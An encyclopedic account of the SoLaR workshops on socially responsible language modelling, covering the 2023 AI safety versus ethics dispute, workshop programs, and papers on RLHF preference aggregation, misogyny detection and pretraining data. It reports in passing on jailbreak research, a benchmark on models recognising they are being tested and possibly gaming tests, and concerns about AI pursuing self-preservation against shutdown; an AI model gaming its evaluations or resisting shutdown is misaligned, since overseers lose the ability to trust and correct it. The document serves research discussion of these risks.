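# SoLaR: the Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research workshop

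## Two research communities and the reasons for a joint workshop

Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) is a one-day academic workshop on the safety, ethics and social effects of language models (LMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. It has met three times, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in New Orleans in December 2023 and in Vancouver in December 2024, and at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in October 2025. Members of the AI safety and AI ethics camps argued in public for much of 2023. The workshop's stated aim in 2024 was to get AI safety researchers working with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, and technical researchers working with policy researchers.

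A NeurIPS workshop is a small conference inside a large one, with its own organizers, who issue a call for papers, recruit reviewers and invite speakers. Most accepted papers get a poster, and a few get a short talk. Workshops like SoLaR are non-archival: they publish no formal proceedings, so authors can still submit the same paper to a main conference or a journal later. Authors risk little by submitting unfinished or unusual work, but acceptance is weaker evidence of a paper's quality than acceptance to the main conference. The schedule in NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023) lists 40-minute invited talks, five-minute slots for a few chosen papers, an hour-long panel and 90 minutes of posters. The posters matter as much as the talks in a workshop meant to introduce people who don't know each other, because authors stand beside their work and anyone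 walking past can debate it with them.

### The two communities

Researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (the FATE community) mainly study the harm AI systems do to people now. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues trace the field through studies of bias in image recognition, in language models' internal representations of words, and in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They also include research on the workers whose labor goes into these systems. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the field attributes such failures to whole sociotechnical systems, meaning the technology and the people, institutions and rules around it, which can perpetuate and enlarge old inequities. The field therefore proposes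 regulation, institutional oversight, and involving the people affected in design.

The AI safety community worries mainly about AI systems that are misaligned, misused or beyond human control, up to the point of catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller trace the community to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more intelligent than people. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the worry into five engineering problems. Designers have to keep a system from causing damage while pursuing its goal, from earning its reward by a trick ("reward hacking") and from experimenting dangerously while it learns. They also have to supervise work that people cannot easily check, and make the system cope with conditions unlike its training. Safety researchers tend to attribute problems to a badly specified objective, whereas FATE researchers attribute them to the unjust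 institutions that use the software.

Both groups use the word "alignment", but they mean different things by it. In safety research it usually means getting a system to pursue the objective that people intend. FATE researchers ask whose objective that is. The meaning of "safety" has also changed over time. According to the blog post *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, by a founding research director of the UK's AI safety institute, people worried about extinction took up the term "AI safety" around 2015, partly to gain legitimacy by including problems like preventing self-driving cars from crashing. The term later shifted back toward the extinction problem.

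The two communities also publish in different places. FATE research has two main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Safety research has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. To assemble a comparable set of safety papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had to gather many from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because so much new work appears as preprints and blog posts. Some of it goes to the AI Alignment Forum, a website whose moderators decide who has enough expertise to contribute. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe the forum as a substitute for a journal. The big machine learning conferences publish papers from both communities, so they are a sensible place for a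 joint workshop. Later studies of papers and co-authorship, however, found the two groups working largely apart even there.

Each side has a standing complaint about the other. The FATE complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument", is that talent, money and attention are limited, and when they go to improbable future disasters, the people AI already harms, disproportionately members of marginalized groups, have to wait. The other side's complaint, the "scoping argument", is that a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right but still give an engineer nothing to implement in a model or its training. The distraction argument depends on the factual premise that concern for one kind of risk reduces concern for the other. The scoping argument is weaker against FATE proposals for audits or liability rules, which were never meant as instructions for training a model.

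### The dispute of 2023

The dispute intensified on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It warned of propaganda, lost jobs, and nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace people. Its first note cited two works to support the claim that AI poses profound risks: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper that criticized large language models for their environmental costs and biases.

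On 31 March Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected, through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), to their paper being used to support the open letter. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says that the harms of "so-called AI" are "real and present" and come from the acts of people and corporations. The longer text, which PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes at length, names these harms: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to build products that profit a few, synthetic media reproduce oppression and pollute the supply of information, and power gathers in a few hands, which deepens inequality. In an interview for Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege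 that some of us don't ..."

The two texts propose more similar remedies than their tone suggests. The letter asked for new regulators, audits, liability for harm and watermarks to identify synthetic media. In their reply, the Stochastic Parrots authors asked for transparency and accountability. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they also agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. Both texts object to a few technology executives deciding everyone's future, but they disagree about what the danger is. The reply called talk of "powerful digital minds" hype that advertised the products and shifted responsibility from the builders to the machine. It also asked for an end to exploitative labor practices, which the letter did not mention.

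Another critic of the letter, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, does not fit neatly into either camp. Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut whose work the letter also cited, had co-written a paper for AIES in 2022 on current AI as a possible contributor to existential risk. Dori-Hacohen told Reuters that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to make such risks worse.

A second statement, released on 30 May, was a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The center, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the statement. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. David Krueger,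 then a machine learning professor at Cambridge, helped start the effort. Krueger has told a Canadian parliamentary committee, "I initiated a statement", and Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press wrote on the day of its release that Krueger "helped push for the letter". Both accounts are consistent with Krueger starting the effort and the center carrying it out, though "initiated" is Krueger's own word. Krueger later became one of the twelve organizers of the first SoLaR, which also invited the statement's critics.

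Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, answered the distraction charge by telling O'Brien that society could manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" of AI products and still begin work on catastrophes that might lie ahead. He said nuclear scientists in the 1930s had been right to urge care before anyone had a bomb. This is the safety side's best argument. Society can often learn from a harm and correct it afterwards, but it could not do so after an extinction, so waiting for proof is a bad policy even if the probability is low. The argument does not depend on the chatbots of 2023 being dangerous in this way, and Hendrycks said that they were not.

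In Scientific American, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna replied to the extinction statement by listing harms that had already occurred: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software. The list shows that present harms are serious but doesn't rule out future ones. A better argument for the FATE side comes from the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, whose article on AI and nuclear regulation is among the readings in Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024). Khlaaf argues that if governments cannot stop algorithmic discrimination today, they are badly prepared to trace and control the cascading risks of stronger systems. On this view, work on present harms is also the practice needed for any later emergency, and a safety researcher can accept that without giving up any belief about extinction.

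The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made a related argument that year in the journal *Science*, in "AI safety on whose terms?". In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar says they opposed a narrowly technical approach and wanted the study of AI's risks to include the broader social systems to which the technology belongs. According to Data & Society's summary, they thought the technical agenda left out how to hold the companies accountable and how to govern a technology that might transform society. Unlike the Stochastic Parrots authors, Lazar and Nelson kept the word "safety" and tried to broaden its meaning, which gave people from both camps a reason to meet.

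### The case for working together

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways the two communities can deal with their differences. The communities can attack each other, as in much of the exchange above, or ignore each other. They can share a venue but talk past one another in separate sessions ("compartmentalized coexistence"). Or they can attempt "critical bridging", where they set out their disagreements openly and still define some problems together. A joint workshop can easily end up as coexistence, because the program looks unified even if the two sides don't engage with each other, and each side may adopt the other's vocabulary without changing what it does.

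Krueger gave safety researchers the strongest reason to attempt more than that. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a short talk dated 9 December, a week before the first SoLaR, Krueger (2023) told an audience from the safety community that its problem was not purely technical. Krueger argued that a company that keeps people in the loop may need weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do, while an automated system could act in milliseconds. The more capable the system, the more the company gives up by waiting. Krueger dislikes the common phrase "alignment tax" for this kind of sacrifice because it suggests that a developer can pay once and then own a safe system, when much of the expense lies in finding out whether the system is safe.

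The next step in the argument is that companies will invest too little in preventing catastrophes, because this kind of safety is a common good. Suppose a developer can earn a billion dollars from a system that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is about 8,000 expected deaths, and almost none of that loss falls on the developer. Partial success at alignment can even make matters worse, because nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, but one that mostly works is profitable long before it is trustworthy. Krueger calls this the "ditch of danger".

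Solving alignment would not close the gap either. If AI did exactly what its developer wanted, the developer could gain enormous power, and if it did what each user wanted, the result might be something like anarchy. Krueger concluded that researchers should do much more to support governance, that the FATE community had relevant expertise, and that "nobody in our community actually really understands that community very well." The argument is persuasive about the need for institutions, but it gives FATE researchers less reason to attend, since they would be applying their skills to a priority that many of them reject.

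The agenda by Curtis and colleagues, which Krueger co-wrote, offers them more. It grew out of conversations in 2023, mostly at a workshop in Berkeley, and appeared online in March 2025. It proposes, among other things, studying AI accidents in their social setting and creating a process for collecting a wide range of people's views on the fairness and safety of powerful systems before release. People worried about discrimination and people worried about loss of control could both want either of these.

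Safety and FATE researchers had tried such cooperation a few weeks before Krueger's talk, at a workshop on 16 and 17 November 2023. Stanford's ethics center and its institute for human-centered AI held it together with Lazar's laboratory at the Australian National University. Valenzuela and Harding, two Stanford doctoral students, wrote the account of the workshop.

The first division among the participants was cultural. Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA described AI safety as a community with its own vocabulary, founding texts and standards of knowledge. It is closely tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour, and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Online forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions connect its members. Ahmed thought that FATE researchers could learn from how the community is organized. But such a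 uniform group risks shutting out people who do not share its background.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT formalized that worry in a result proved with Simon Zhuang. Suppose a person's well-being depends on several independent features of the world, and a machine maximizes a proxy that counts only some of them. Under mild assumptions, the machine eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off, because it keeps extracting value from the uncounted features to raise the counted ones. Safety researchers use this to explain why a slightly wrong objective can be disastrous. Hadfield-Menell then let each feature stand for what a different person cares about. The same proof then implies that anyone the designers leave out is actively harmed rather than merely missing the benefits. So a core safety argument yields a FATE conclusion about inclusion. Audience members pointed out that the conclusion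 might not follow if the features are not independent, as they may well not be in real systems.

Participants disagreed about alignment throughout the other sessions. Eight months after the pause letter, Dori-Hacohen objected that alignment research assumes all humans want the same things, when people disagree politically and philosophically about what those things are. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech proposed aligning systems with the norms of the communities that use them, and the audience asked who within a community gets to set the norms. Participants also worried that formal models could oversimplify an idea such as intersectionality, the way several kinds of disadvantage combine, so much that it would no longer be useful.

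The two communities found common ground when they discussed particular methods. Many chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. Participants widely agreed that RLHF is limited as a way to align models with human interests, and many thought that it comes too late in a model's development. Both communities also had an interest in whose preferences are used. Deep Ganguli of the AI company Anthropic reported an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans voted on written principles for a model and proposed new ones. The model trained on the public's principles performed as well as one trained on the company's and showed slightly less bias on a standard test. A Google DeepMind team had drawn up rules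 from focus groups with marginalized Americans, and these too differed from the developers' versions. The audience asked whether a company should run democratic exercises at all, and noted that community advocacy groups were missing from most safety work.

Valenzuela and Harding report that participants said throughout that the best hope was to widen the coalition. Lazar went further, and in the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* called the event "proof positive" that technical work and the study of power belong together. But Lazar was a co-organizer, and the participants had already agreed to come. None of the talks that Valenzuela and Harding summarize defended the extinction statement or directly attacked it. The participants found that they could work on the same methods, but the spring's argument over which risks should come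 first remained unresolved.

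## The first edition: New Orleans, December 2023

The first SoLaR took place on Saturday 16 December 2023, a month after the Stanford workshop. NeurIPS lists twelve organizers: Usman Anwar, Su Lin Blodgett, Samuel Bowman, Alan Chan, Xin Chen, Yawen Duan, Kawin Ethayarajh, Jakob Foerster, Robert Kirk, David Krueger, Roberta Raileanu and Laura Ruis. Krueger came from the safety community. Chan co-wrote three of the accepted papers. In one, Chan, Krueger and others warned that cheap fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) could help malicious groups adapt models that anyone can download. Another proposed an international consortium to evaluate AI risks, and the third tested how well language models cooperate in a variant of the board game Diplomacy.

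The organizers wanted researchers to address the risks of language models from the early stages of development. Their announcement listed safety alongside fairness, equity, accountability and transparency. They also invited papers from philosophy, law and policy, and several policy researchers responded. Carson Ezell and Abraham Loeb argued that US agencies that each oversee one sector will miss harms that appear across many sectors. They proposed monitoring general-purpose models after release, perhaps through a new agency. Markus Anderljung and colleagues wrote that outsiders need access, independence and resources, among other things, to scrutinize the most advanced models.

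### The program

The workshop ran from 8:30 a.m. to 5:30 p.m. Diyi Yang gave the first invited talk, "LLM As A Cultural Interlocutor?" (LLM stands for large language model), and Deborah Raji followed with "Grounded Evaluations for Assessing Real-World Harms". Late in the morning, the economist Anton Korinek spoke on "Economic Disruption and Alignment of LLMs". After the poster session, Yejin Choi presented "Can LLMs Keep a Secret and Serve Pluralistic Values?" and Andy Zou presented "Universal Jailbreaks". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Owain Evans closed the day with "Can LLMs reason without Chain-of-Thought?" Chain-of-thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

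Judging by the titles, the talks closest to FATE research came first and those closest to safety research came last, so someone interested in only one of the two could have skipped half the day. The short talks partly offset this separation. Those between Zou's and Evans's talks included one on a dataset about misogyny and one on an attempt to make an AI assistant infer its users' norms from their behavior in a simulated bargaining game.

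The panel took place mid-morning. NeurIPS's *Panel on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research* (2023) lists Sara Hooker as moderator and David Bau, Roger Grosse, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Stella Biderman as panelists. Two of the panelists also had papers at the workshop. Bau and colleagues had built a monitor that stops an AI agent when it does something unsafe during a test on the open internet, and Prabhakaran and colleagues proposed a way to analyze how training data represent people.

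The best paper, "Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4" by Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach, found that GPT-4's safety training covered some languages far less well than others. It argued that this gap puts all users at risk, not only speakers of the neglected languages.

A poster by Swanand Kadhe and colleagues also linked the two fields. They studied "unlearning", which removes the influence of unwanted training data without retraining the whole model. One popular method splits the data among several models and combines their answers. Kadhe's team found that this can make the results less fair, and proposed corrections to apply afterwards.

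### Disagreement among annotators

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues examined the word "alignment", which the two communities used differently. They compared it to an "empty signifier", a term from post-structuralist political theory for a word that can unite people with different aims because it has no settled meaning. Researchers give the word a measurable meaning when they build a dataset. Kirk and colleagues offered a framework for specifying which aspects of a model's behavior matter, how to define them, and who decides.

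RLHF contains an answer to the question of who decides, though developers may not notice it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, a longer version of their workshop paper, proved that the method amounts to a vote. They studied preference learning, the step that models people's choices. The usual method gives each answer a score, u, and assumes that a person picks answer a over answer b with probability

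exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a wider gap makes the choice more predictable. The method finds the scores that best fit the recorded choices. It doesn't account for what Siththaranjan and colleagues call "hidden context", anything that influenced a choice but is missing from the data, such as who made the choice.

Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer answer A, valuing it at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% strongly prefer B, valuing it at 5 and A at 0. B does more good overall, because its average value is 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 and A's is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. But annotators report only which answer they prefer, so A wins 60% of the comparisons however strongly the minority prefers B. A's fitted score is therefore higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

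With two answers, this is majority rule. With more than two, the learned scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average share of the vote against each of the others. The proof is for unlimited data in which every pair is equally likely to appear. Roughly, the result holds because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate match its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted rate.

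Under Borda count, adding an answer that nobody ranks first can reverse the order of two others. If the majority ranks a new answer C last and the minority ranks it between B and A, A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, so its average is 60%. B gets 40% against A but 100% against C, so its average is 70% and it now wins. The majority can reverse this by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which lowers B's average to 40% and lets A win. Voting theorists have long known that Borda count can reward this kind of misreporting, and RLHF inherits the weakness. Paid annotators may have little reason to misreport their preferences, but an organized group of users rating a public chatbot might.

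Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other information to details about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money. Hadfield-Menell had argued at Stanford that leaving people out of an objective can actively harm them. In this example, the low-income students are in the data and are still harmed, because the method counts their choices but not how much is at stake for them.

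Average utility is not obviously the right standard either, because it can favor the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. They also proved that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. But preference learning ranks answers correctly by average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, so the errors come from disagreements that affect some answers more than others.

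Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. A developer who sees a wide range knows that people may be judging the answer by different standards. They tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The model had no information about which standard applied to each comparison, but the method detected the conflict. In the mean-and-variance version, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the mixture.

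A developer can also be cautious by ranking answers by a score near the bottom of their range, so that an answer does well only if it is acceptable by nearly every standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on pairs of safe and harmful replies to jailbreak prompts. An ordinary preference model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of cases. The new method did so in 32.1% of cases without the caution, and in 13.4% with the best cautious version. That version was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model at picking the more helpful answer to harmless questions, at 66.2% against 68.2%. Developers have since replaced the models of 2023, so these rates are mainly of historical interest, but the theorem applies to any model that learns from comparisons in this way. The method can identify contentious answers, but people still have to choose whose view should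 prevail.

Sheppard, Richter and colleagues (2023) faced the same problem in *Subtle Misogyny Detection and Mitigation* and chose a different rule. The team, from the AI institute Mila in Montreal, the research institute Data & Society, IBM and elsewhere, wanted to detect the misogyny that occurs in ordinary conversation. Most earlier datasets came from social media, where blatant abuse is so common that a model may learn to detect little else. The team instead used three-sentence passages from the subtitles of American films of the previous ten years. They chose 70% of the passages for containing a word such as "she" or "woman", and the rest at random.

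Sheppard, Richter and colleagues (2024) describe the finished dataset in *Biasly*. They hired ten annotators with training in linguistics, gender studies or both, paid them 25 Canadian dollars an hour, and worked out the categories of misogyny with them. Three annotators judged whether each of the 10,000 passages contained misogyny, what kind, and how severe it was on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Where possible, they also rewrote the misogynistic passages. In one mild example, a speaker called a grown woman "girl", and the annotators deleted the word. The average severity was 345 for the misogynistic originals and 54 for the rewrites.

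Even these trained annotators often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sheppard and colleagues labelled a passage misogynistic if any one annotator did, so that the majority could not overrule a minority. Under this rule, 3,159 passages, or about 32%, got the label. The rule catches misogyny that only one of the three annotators notices, but it also lets one annotator's idiosyncratic or mistaken judgment get a passage labelled misogynistic.

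The best model trained on the data, a small language model called DeBERTa v3, scored 0.807 on F1, which combines how many cases a model catches with how many of its alarms are correct (1 is perfect). It missed 85 misogynistic passages in the test set, and in 69 of those only one of the three annotators had seen any misogyny. Its errors therefore partly undid the decision to label a passage misogynistic if even one annotator did. Sheppard and colleagues proposed to model individual annotators in future, which would keep the hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues had shown to matter.

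They also recognized that someone could use the rewrites to make misogynistic text subtler and get it past existing filters. They released the dataset openly anyway, reasoning that better detection requires examples of what current tools miss. The 2024 paper appeared in the findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual conference, and later researchers have built on the idea. *BiaSWE* (2025), which introduced a Swedish misogyny dataset, cites Biasly as work on less explicit forms of misogyny. The models that Sheppard and colleagues tested were already modest for their time, so the scores are most useful as a baseline.

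### Training data and tests

A language model first learns from a pretraining dataset, a selection of text taken mostly from the web. At the workshop, Meera Desai, Abigail Jacobs and Dallas Card of the University of Michigan argued that researchers should treat these datasets as a kind of archive. Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues published an expanded version, *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, in the journal *Patterns* in April 2024.

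Archivists call deciding what is worth keeping "appraisal". They record where material came from, and over time they have learned to ask whose documents are missing, because historians can write only about what survives. People who build pretraining datasets make similar decisions, mostly with automatic filters and often without explaining them. For WebText, the dataset behind GPT-2, OpenAI took pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three "karma", the site's measure of approval. Other developers keep text that resembles Wikipedia. Desai and colleagues cite research showing that quality filters of this kind tend to discard writing from poorer, less educated and rural areas.

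Filters for offensive language can fail in two ways at once. The creators of C4, a widely used dataset, dropped every page that contained a word from a list of "bad words". Later researchers found that this crude filter left plenty of harmful text in the dataset, which a safety researcher would object to. It also disproportionately removed pages that mentioned sexual minorities or used African American English, which a fairness researcher would object to.

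A bad decision is also hard to reverse. The Pile, a dataset that the panelist Stella Biderman helped create, disappeared from the web after a copyright complaint about a collection of books in it, yet researchers still use and cite it. Google researchers trained the language model BERT partly on BookCorpus, which academics had assembled for a different purpose. BookCorpus's creators no longer distribute it, but copies remain available elsewhere.

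Desai and colleagues recommend that dataset builders document why they excluded material as well as what they included, even when they cannot share the data. They also want better tools for searching the data, and a way for affected communities to help set the criteria for filters. Involving communities is the hardest of these, because community-built datasets may be impractical at this scale and consultation can add to the unpaid work of marginalized groups. The safety side's "scoping argument" has some force against the archive analogy, since calling a choice "value-laden" does not tell an engineer which choice to make. It has little force against the call for documentation, which any developer could act on. Researchers were still studying how much developers disclose nearly three years after the workshop. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) compares what developers reveal about pretraining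 data across model releases, and argues that describing a model's later training cannot substitute for describing how its developer built the base model.

Poor documentation also makes tests less trustworthy. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. Laine, Meinke and Evans, in *Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs*, studied another problem, that a model may recognize it is being tested and behave differently. They use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and its ability to draw conclusions from that knowledge. More situational awareness can make a model more helpful, since the model knows what it can do, but it can also let the model game its tests.

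Their benchmark, the Situational Awareness Dataset, had two parts. The first tested whether a model could correctly judge how it could and could not influence the world. The second tested whether it could recognize if a piece of text probably came from pretraining, later training on examples, testing or public use. Only the most capable models did better than chance. Telling a model in the prompt that it was a language model raised its score on the first part by 9 to 21 percentage points, so some models had information about language models that they did not apply to themselves until told what they were. The effect on the second part was mixed. That part included distinguishing a test from real use, which a model would need to do in order to cheat.

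These results are for 2023 models and don't show what current models can do. They also show only whether a model could answer questions about its situation, and a model might recognize a test but behave the same way in it. If models do behave differently when tested, the problem also affects work outside catastrophic risk research. For example, an auditor who checks a hiring model for discrimination has to assume that it will treat real applicants the way it treated the test cases.

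## The second edition: Vancouver, December 2024

SoLaR met for the second time on Saturday 14 December 2024, in Vancouver. In the description that NeurIPS published with the schedule, the organizers said they wanted to highlight important research directions across the sub-communities that work on responsible language models. They also wanted to promote collaboration and dialogue between communities, such as between AI safety and FATE, or between technical and policy researchers. In 2023 they had referred only to experts from "various domains".

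Half of the twelve organizers had stayed on: Anwar, Chan, Chen, Duan, Robert Kirk and Krueger. The six new organizers, mostly researchers in natural language processing, were Yejin Choi (who had spoken at the first workshop), Liwei Jiang, Valentina Pyatkin, Maarten Sap, Abulhair Saparov and Kayo Yin. Choi, Jiang, Pyatkin and Sap also co-wrote an accepted poster on a content moderation system that people can inspect and adjust.

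### The call for papers

SoLaR's *Call for Papers* (2024) covered privacy and security, bias and exclusion, safety and alignment, auditing, transparency, and the risks of new kinds of input and output. It also covered the crowdworkers behind language models and models for languages with little digital text. The reading list included "Stochastic Parrots", the paper at the center of the 2023 dispute, and a long agenda of open problems in alignment and safety that Anwar and Saparov co-wrote.

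The organizers set up two tracks with separate pools of reviewers. The technical track was mainly for quantitative work, such as experiments, algorithms and mathematical theory. The sociotechnical track took policy proposals, qualitative studies and conceptual work from fields like philosophy and law. Separate reviewers matter because people judge a paper by the standards of their own discipline. A machine learning reviewer may reject an argument about liability law for lacking baselines and statistical tests, and probably can't tell whether the argument is good.

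As a rule of thumb, the organizers suggested that a paper suitable for FAccT or AIES, the two main FATE conferences, would also suit the sociotechnical track. But FAccT also publishes quantitative studies of bias, which fit the technical track equally well. In practice the tracks divided papers by method more than by community, so a fairness researcher and a safety researcher who had both run experiments could get the same reviewers. The drawback was that a policy paper could go through review without any machine learning researcher reading it. The organizers of SoLaR (2025) kept two tracks but changed the boundary between them.

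Authors had until 14 September to submit up to five pages, excluding references. Review was double-blind (authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities), and each paper had at least two reviewers. The organizers encouraged but did not require a "Social Impacts Statement" about the ethics of the work and its possible consequences. The workshop again had no formal proceedings, and authors could submit the same paper to NeurIPS itself or to ICLR, another large machine learning conference.

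One submission rule favored people from other fields. Scientific papers could not already have appeared in an archival venue, but non-scientific papers could, as long as the venue was outside mainstream machine learning. A legal scholar could therefore submit a published article, which is much less work than writing a new paper for a workshop unfamiliar to law faculties.

### The invited talks

The day began with two technical talks. Been Kim of Google DeepMind gave "Towards Interpretability for Humanity". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University followed with "LLM Robustness: Recent progress and the challenges ahead". Kolter had co-written a well-known paper on universal jailbreaks with Andy Zou, who had spoken on the subject at the first SoLaR.

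In the afternoon, Rida Qadri of Google spoke on "AI's Cultural Futures", and Peter Henderson of Princeton spoke on aligning machine learning and law for real-world use. Hannah Rose Kirk, lead author of the "empty signifier" paper at the first workshop, gave "A Tale of Two RCTs", about building evidence inside the UK government on the social impacts of advanced AI. An RCT, or randomized controlled trial, assigns people to groups at random, so researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the treatment. Such trials are rare in this field, where most claims about social harm rest on tests of the model alone. Kirk also led the PRISM project, a study of how people's feedback on language models differs, which won a best paper award at the main conference, according to Meedan's *NeurIPS award-winning paper on diverse feedback for LLMs*.

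As in 2023, the invited talks were grouped by subject. The panel, at 3:20 p.m., was harder to assign to either side.

### The panel on AGI

The organizers had announced a panel on whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing "AGI-like, more capable and more general-purpose" language models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. The organizers called the question timely because several leading AI laboratories were explicitly trying to build AGI.

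The panelists were Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell and Jeff Clune. Jakob Foerster, one of the 2023 organizers, moderated. Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had co-written "Stochastic Parrots" and publicly objected when the pause letter cited it. She and Bengio had thus been on opposite sides of the 2023 dispute. NeurIPS has a video of the discussion, but there appears to be no transcript or written account. The panelists' statements and writing elsewhere give some idea of their views.

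Bengio mainly fears machines with goals of their own, rather than capable machines in general. In Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*, Bengio warns that an AI whose dominant goal is self-preservation could come into conflict with human well-being, and compares it to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills its crew to avoid being switched off. A month after the panel, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Bengio called for regulation and for massive investment in safety alongside work on capabilities (Digital Watch's *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) summarizes the debate). A year later Bengio returned to Davos to present "scientist AI", a system that makes honest predictions without favoring any outcome. According to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), such a system could also guard against other AI systems that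 develop unwanted goals.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, dismissed the fear of losing control in the 2025 debate and, according to RCR Wireless' *AGI at Davos*, argued that AI is a tool that will do immense good as it gets cheaper. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when Research Money interviewed Bengio, gave a better reply, that the risk is essentially an engineering problem and engineers can solve it. His answer doesn't assume that AI will remain a passive tool. But engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, and Bengio worries about a failure that might leave nobody to study it.

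Scientist AI has a different weakness, which is that a user can easily turn a good predictor into an agent. The user can ask which action would most probably bring about some result, carry it out and ask again. Companies that can sell agents have a strong incentive to automate those steps. Bengio's proposal would need rules about how people use such a system as well as a new way of training it.

Mitchell reached a similar conclusion from the other direction, saying at a conference covered by SCTY that developers should not build fully autonomous AI agents. This would rule out some of what Bengio fears, and it fits the older FATE demand that people and companies stay answerable for what their software does. But the word "fully" lets a company say that its agent is under human control because an employee approves each action, even if the employee has stopped reading the requests. If Krueger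 is right about how much human oversight slows a company down, competition will steadily weaken whatever control remains. Mitchell's position also doesn't settle the panel's question, since a very general system could still wait for a person's permission before acting.

Clune, of the University of British Columbia, was the panelist most involved in building such systems. In August 2024 Clune and Foerster had co-written a paper on "The AI Scientist", a system meant to automate machine learning research from idea to manuscript. But Clune had also joined Bengio, Krueger and others that year in calling for far more spending on safety, in a *Science* article on managing extreme risks from AI. The two papers suggest that Clune believes the work can go on responsibly if safety research keeps up. Automated research makes that condition harder to meet, because it may speed up work on capabilities,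 where progress is easy to measure, more than work on safety.

### Training a model to please its users

NeurIPS lists 71 accepted papers, six of them spotlights. Each spotlight got a ten-minute talk, twice as long as the previous year's short talks. The talk most clearly of interest to both communities was about what happens when a company trains a chatbot on its users' ratings.

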